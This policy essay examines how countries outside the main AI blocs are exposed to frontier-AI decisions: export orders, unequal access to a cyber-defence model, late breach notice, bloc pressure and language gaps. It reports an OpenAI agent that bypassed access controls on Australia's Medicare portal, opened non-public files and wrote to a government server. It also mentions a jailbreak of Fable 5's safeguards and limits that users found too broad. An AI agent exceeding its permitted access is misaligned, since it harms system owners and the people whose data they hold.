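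Loss of control also differs from climate change in that no country would be hit first. Rising seas threaten Majuro long before they threaten Berlin, which gave de Brum of the Marshall Islands unusual moral authority, but an AI system that nobody could control would threaten both cities at once. Job losses are more like climate change, because the Philippines and Kenya could show that automating call centres would hurt them first and could ask for a specific remedy, such as a retraining fund.

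Even the islands' success had limited effects. The year 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level. The goal did change policy, though. A 2018 scientific report on 1.5°C helped persuade many governments to promise net-zero emissions by about 2050. That report came nine years after Copenhagen. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, governments that started a similar campaign on AI in 2026 would have about two years before the automated coder arrived.

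### Evidence that a seat brings influence

Researchers could start with the drafts of the New Delhi declaration. India and its working groups must have had versions earlier than the one circulated on 10 February, along with comments from other governments. If Rwanda proposed a sentence on training public officials and it stayed in the text, Rwanda's seat gave it some influence. If the text hardly changed after India's first draft, co-chairing a group gave a government less influence than it seemed to.

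The language commitments allow a better test, because they concern what companies do. Researchers could record which languages each developer tested before February 2026 and which it tests a year or two later. They could then compare languages whose governments had pressed for testing with others that have similar numbers of speakers and amounts of online text. If testing in Kiswahili and Hindi improved much faster than in comparable languages, government pressure would be a likely reason. If testing improved at a similar pace in all of them, companies were probably just looking for customers.

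For frontier risk, evidence that a seat has changed anything would have to come from decisions about models. Suppose testers in Nairobi found that a new system gave instructions for a cyberattack when asked in Kiswahili, and its developer postponed the release to fix the problem. If the company's records showed that its own tests had missed the fault and that it would otherwise have released the system on time, Kenya's seat would have changed the outcome. No case like that is publicly known. Even Britain, which has far better access to unreleased models than Kenya does, would find it hard to prove how often its findings have delayed a release.

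## How the gap affects policy

Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and Malawi does not, but it is hard to name anything Malawi has lost as a result. In principle, a government that pays little attention to frontier AI may fail to prepare for it, and a government without a voice has to accept decisions made by others, however closely it follows the subject. But many of these governments also lack chips, AI companies and money, which could produce the same results, so the gap is a cause only where more attention or a seat would have changed what happened.

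### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order and says the company had to switch both models off for all customers, including Americans, in order to comply. Presumably it could not tell which customers were foreign. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

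Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company, which had an interest in playing the problem down, said the method had turned up only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

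Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the order, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). In return, MeriTalk reports, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and work more closely with the US government.

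Washington probably did not consult other governments, though the evidence is thin. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* notes that the order came without advance notice and describes African governments as reading about it in the news the following Monday. If officials did not warn the company, they are unlikely to have warned Accra or Nairobi, but that is an inference rather than a first-hand account from either side.

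Foreign governments have no say in American export controls, so the Commerce Department can withdraw a tool that their hospitals or banks use, and they have nowhere to appeal. The June order against Fable 5 did little damage because the model had been public for barely a week and few institutions depended on it. The same order two years later, against a model that ran a country's customs service, would do far more harm.

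Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government's dispute with Anthropic would not explain that request, though it could mean that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Defense Department had then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

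Attending AI summits would not have kept a country from losing access to Fable 5 in June. Japan, France and Germany belong to almost every group that discusses AI, and they lost access at the same time as countries that belong to none. Paying more attention to AI could have helped a little, since a ministry that followed the subject closely might have kept a second supplier ready.

### Who could use Mythos for defence

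Losing access to a restricted model matters more when a country needs it for protection. Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. Anthropic therefore gave an early version, Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join.

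Anthropic did not publish the list of countries. Business Today (2026) lists 14 that the Financial Times named: eight in Europe, plus Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, although at least two countries remain unnamed. Some organisations outside the West could therefore get the model, but the reported ones were all in Asia. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) cites officials who put the number of Indian organisations getting access in single digits, and the government was trying to add more.

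African power companies may be missing from the list because of Anthropic's selection criteria, rather than because African governments had no part in drawing it up. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Ghana has about 35 million people, so an attack on its electricity company alone would fall well short. New Zealand has only about five million, but an organisation there can maintain software that people use all over the world. A country that mostly buys its software has few candidates under these criteria, even if its diplomats lobby for inclusion.

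Scarce computing power may also have kept the list short. In the spring the White House objected to wider access, saying Anthropic lacked the computing power for it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). Whatever its real reason, the American government was commenting on who should get the model, and Anthropic later said it had worked closely with that government before expanding the programme. India's government lobbied for a place on the list, and others may have too, but Washington could influence who was on it.

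Ghana still benefits from Glasswing when a partner repairs a program that Ghanaian banks also run, because those banks become safer once they install the update. A tax portal that Ghana's own contractors wrote gets no such benefit. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that is right, attackers could use such models against the portal by the middle of 2027, and its defenders may never have had access to one.

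### Eighty-four days before Canberra heard

A government may need to be warned about an accident involving an AI model even if it never asked for access to that model. The best-documented case is in Australia, where an OpenAI agent looking up health spending bypassed access controls on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website. It opened non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Investigators are checking whether it also reached three other government systems. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent is not believed to have seen any personal information.

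| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the site |
| August | OpenAI notices, during a review of what its agents had been doing |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs the site |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cybersecurity centre |
| 23 September | Albanese tells the public, from New York |

The date of the breach comes from a Turkish news report, *Avustralya Başbakanı, OpenAI ajanının Medicare portalına yetkisiz eriştiğini açıkladı*, which adds that OpenAI sent its notice to the agency's general email address. Albanese called that unacceptable.

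OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach. The company had learned of it at some point in August, so it waited between 10 and 40 days before writing. For the first 44 to 74 days, neither the company nor the government had noticed the breach. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian report based on Reuters, says an Australian task force will examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion. Better government monitoring might have saved more time than an earlier email from OpenAI.

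Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, joined the leaders' meeting in Seoul and helped found the network of safety institutes, but none of this gave it a right to prompt notice. The divide may therefore be between countries that host AI developers and all others, rather than between the West and the rest, but one case can't establish that. Researchers would need to know how quickly OpenAI told the US government about comparable intrusions into American systems. If the US government also waited weeks, the problem is that companies are slow to notify any government.

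A poorer country might fare worse than Australia. Albanese could complain directly to Sam Altman and had a cybersecurity agency ready to investigate. An email to the general address of Togo's health ministry might go unread, and even if someone read it, the ministry might have nobody to examine the server. These are reasonable guesses about Togo, not findings.

African governments appear in the companies' own reports of misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic published case studies of people using its Claude models for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. They included cases from Kenya, Mali, Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). Comparing when these five governments and some Western ones learned of such cases would be a better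 test than the Medicare breach alone.

A legal duty to report intrusions would help more than an invitation to a summit. If Australian law required AI companies to report any intrusion by their agents within, say, three days of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to notify the government by 3 September at the latest, and perhaps a month earlier. Australia can impose such a duty because OpenAI wants to do business there. Togo could pass the same law, but the company might find it easier to leave than to comply. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would not help Australia or Togo.

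### Kazakhstan joins both blocs

A government that can't count on access or warnings has reason to seek a powerful ally, and the two developer states, the United States and China, are both recruiting partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group concerned with AI supply chains. China promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 governments founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

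| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Minerals, energy, chips and data centres | Cooperation on AI, the digital divide and common approaches to governance |
| Some members | Britain, India, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates | Brazil, China, Egypt, Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan, Russia |
| What Kazakhstan wants from it | Chips, factories and American investment | A say in standards, and closer ties with China |

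Neither the US-led Pax Silica nor WAICO is simply a Western or non-Western bloc. *哈萨克斯坦成为地区首个正式加入Pax Silica国际倡议的国家*, a Chinese-language report by Kazakhstan's state news agency, Kazinform, lists the members of Pax Silica, and The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) lists those of WAICO. Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026) also lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama as members of Pax Silica.

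Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls Kazakhstan the only country in both. That may be wrong, since reports from two Kazakh outlets, taken together, place Qatar in both as well.

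Kazakhstan's need for hardware explains most of the American half. Its two national supercomputers run on chips from the American company Nvidia, and the first started late because the country had to wait for a US export licence. A planned "Data Center Valley" in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz would use 100,000 Nvidia processors and cost $10 billion. The country's main Kazakh-language models also build on weights that Meta published. Kazakhstan would have needed these imports even with a seat in every forum.

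Having a say in AI rules matters more in Kazakhstan's dealings with China. Madiyev said countries now compete for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules" as well as for talent and computing power. At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second, before two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General, and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. A government that felt well represented elsewhere might have had less use for WAICO. But Kazakhstan also wants Chinese money and shares a long border with China, so it might well have joined anyway.

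It is getting harder for countries to belong to both the American and Chinese AI blocs. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* reports that the US State Department has said a trusted partner in Pax Silica can't take a substantial part in initiatives that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence". Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from the Central Asian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, says Kazakhstan has reportedly been asked to choose. The threat of exclusion is credible because Ekibastuz is of little use without American chips.

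The effect of this pressure on AI risk policy is less clear. Along with Pax Silica, Madiyev signed a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which promotes "pro-innovation" regulation, according to Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). If Kazakhstan later weakened its AI law to please Washington, after the law took effect in January 2026, that would clearly show a bloc changing a member's safety policy. So far the documented effects are on trade and diplomacy.

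Kazakhstan is also a poor example of low attention, since it has a presidential council, a ministry and a deputy prime minister responsible for AI. It still depends on the two developer states, the United States and China. The Korea Times cites Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who say that British and German access to advanced AI also "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Britain and Germany already sit in every forum that Kazakhstan might want to join.

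Other governments have more room to bargain than Kazakhstan does. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and is considering WAICO. The Saudi company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, while the kingdom buys advanced Nvidia chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls such countries "swing countries", because China needs partners for its coalition and the United States wants to deny it some. Swing countries can bargain for investment, but it is less certain that they can bargain for a say in how companies test frontier models, and there is no clear example yet.

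### Whose safeguards, and in which languages

Fable 5 also returned from the June suspension with safeguards that Anthropic had settled with the US government, and they apply to a hospital technician in Lagos as much as to one in Chicago. In its statement about the order, Anthropic admitted that many users found the model's limits on work such as cybersecurity too broad. A technician in Lagos who asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in her hospital's software may get a refusal, while a Glasswing partner in Belgium can put the same request to Mythos. Anthropic plans to give verified defenders more freedom, which would narrow the difference if people in Lagos can pass the checks.

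Nigeria would quite possibly have agreed to all of those safeguards. Most governments want a model to refuse to help hackers, and a wider negotiation might have produced much the same text, only later. So the case shows that two parties can set terms for everyone, but not that the terms were bad for those who had no part in setting them.

One worry is that people who speak Hausa or Quechua do not help design the tests, so testers check mainly English and other large languages and miss faults in smaller ones. Each step is plausible. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. The company did not specify in its summary which languages they used.

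The UN panel's example of a system that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" shows that such faults exist, but not that a lack of representation caused them. Models learn from text, and some languages have very little of it online. Companies may also earn little revenue from speakers of those languages. A Quechua speaker on a testing committee could get the fault listed, but somebody would still have to collect the text and pay for the repair.

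Foreign testers can't fully check models that are adapted locally. Once Kazakh engineers have retrained Meta's model on Kazakh text, Meta's own test results no longer fully describe it, since retraining can weaken the original safeguards. The people best placed to check the new model are in Kazakhstan. Countries that build on open models may therefore need a testing team at home more than a place in debates in London or San Francisco.

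### What ministries plan for instead

The most ambitious claim is that governments that ignore the forecasts end up with the wrong schools, industries and defences. Good evidence for it would be a government that changed a plan because of a forecast, and a similar government that didn't and did worse. No one can yet tell which government did worse, because the forecast dates have not arrived.

In her remark about the EU budget, Ursula von der Leyen mentioned a dated expectation about AI alongside a spending plan. It is hard to find a comparable case from Asia, Africa, the Middle East or Latin America in which a ministry changed its labour, education, security or industrial policy because of a dated forecast. The evidence would mostly be in budget papers and cabinet minutes in many languages, so such cases may still exist.

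Kazakhstan again comes close to basing policy on a frontier AI forecast. According to RUSI, states are acting on AI partly because rapid gains by the leading laboratories have led many people to expect a faster transformation than earlier technologies brought. That expectation is about frontier AI, though it doesn't include a date. Kazakhstan, where oil makes up about half of exports, has responded by trying to make its government and economy run better and to build an export industry.

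Someone who believes *AI 2027* and a minister who only wants more investment could both approve of Ekibastuz, so it is weak evidence of either attitude. Kazakhstan has also been trying to move away from oil for decades, and its AI policy may be a continuation of that effort. A policy that makes sense only if the forecasts are roughly right would be stronger evidence that a government believes them. For example, a government might stop training junior programmers, or set aside a fund for call-centre workers before any of them lost their jobs.

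Security policy has moved faster. In the spring of 2026, TechCentral's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert* reported on the reaction in Johannesburg. By June, India's central bank had issued advisories about Mythos to the institutions it regulates, according to a headline in the Asia Insurance Post. Mythos already existed, but Anthropic was still restricting it to defenders, so the banks were mainly preparing for criminals to get something similar. They were, in effect, acting on a short-range forecast.

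Governments probably responded differently to Mythos than to the automated coder because Mythos was easier to act on. A bank supervisor can read about 10,000 flaws and knows whom to write to. A labour ministry that reads about an automated coder in 2028 has no such evidence and no regulated companies to instruct. If this is right, distributing more copies of the forecasts would not change much, but translating them into threats that a particular office already handles might change more.

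A government may follow AI forecasts closely and still lack the money to act on them. A minister in Lusaka could read every forecast and still spend her budget on clinics, and from outside her plan would look the same as that of a minister who had read none. Interviews with officials about what they had read and what they rejected would show whether money or attention was lacking.

### What a seat could have changed

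The routes differ in how much of the causal chain anyone has documented.

| Route | What the evidence supports | Would a seat or more attention have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of a model | Shown, though the harm in June was small | A seat, no; attention might have led to a backup |
| Exclusion from cyber-defence tools | Uneven access is shown; lack of voice as the cause is plausible | Lobbying might have added a few organisations |
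| Late warning of accidents | Shown for Australia; plausible for poorer countries | A reporting law would help more than a seat |
| Pressure to join a bloc | Pressure is shown; an effect on safety policy is only asserted | Very little, without chips |
| Tests that miss languages | The faults are shown; lack of voice as the cause is plausible | Perhaps, if someone also paid for the repairs |
| Poor domestic planning | Only asserted so far | Unknown until the forecast dates pass |

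The Atlantic Council's historical comparison supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so US companies sold weakened security products abroad. According to the Council, the government loosened these export controls because open-source software made them hard to enforce, European governments jointly opposed them and American companies wanted the sales. Only the European pressure depended on diplomacy. The EU won freer trade for its own members first, and African countries benefited later without having taken part in the effort.

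Two of those forces already apply to AI. China's open models give other countries an alternative to American ones, and American companies want foreign customers. An African bloc that bought AI services jointly might provide some of the third. It would be a much smaller customer than Europe was in the 1990s, but companies would at least have a reason to respond to it.

Some African governments have dealt directly with AI companies. According to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026), Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research in September 2026, days after the company's threat report named the country. Such an agreement could include a promise, absent from all summit declarations, to warn the Kenyan government directly about misuse of Claude in Kenya.

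The Democratic Republic of the Congo got a more tangible result, official access to Claude. Until that month, Claude was blocked there and people used VPNs to reach it. The digital economy ministry announced the change, which it said followed official outreach to Anthropic. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, points out that neither side has said what the ministry asked for or offered. Anthropic may already have been planning the change. If Claude stays blocked in countries whose ministries have not written to the company, the Congolese letter probably mattered.
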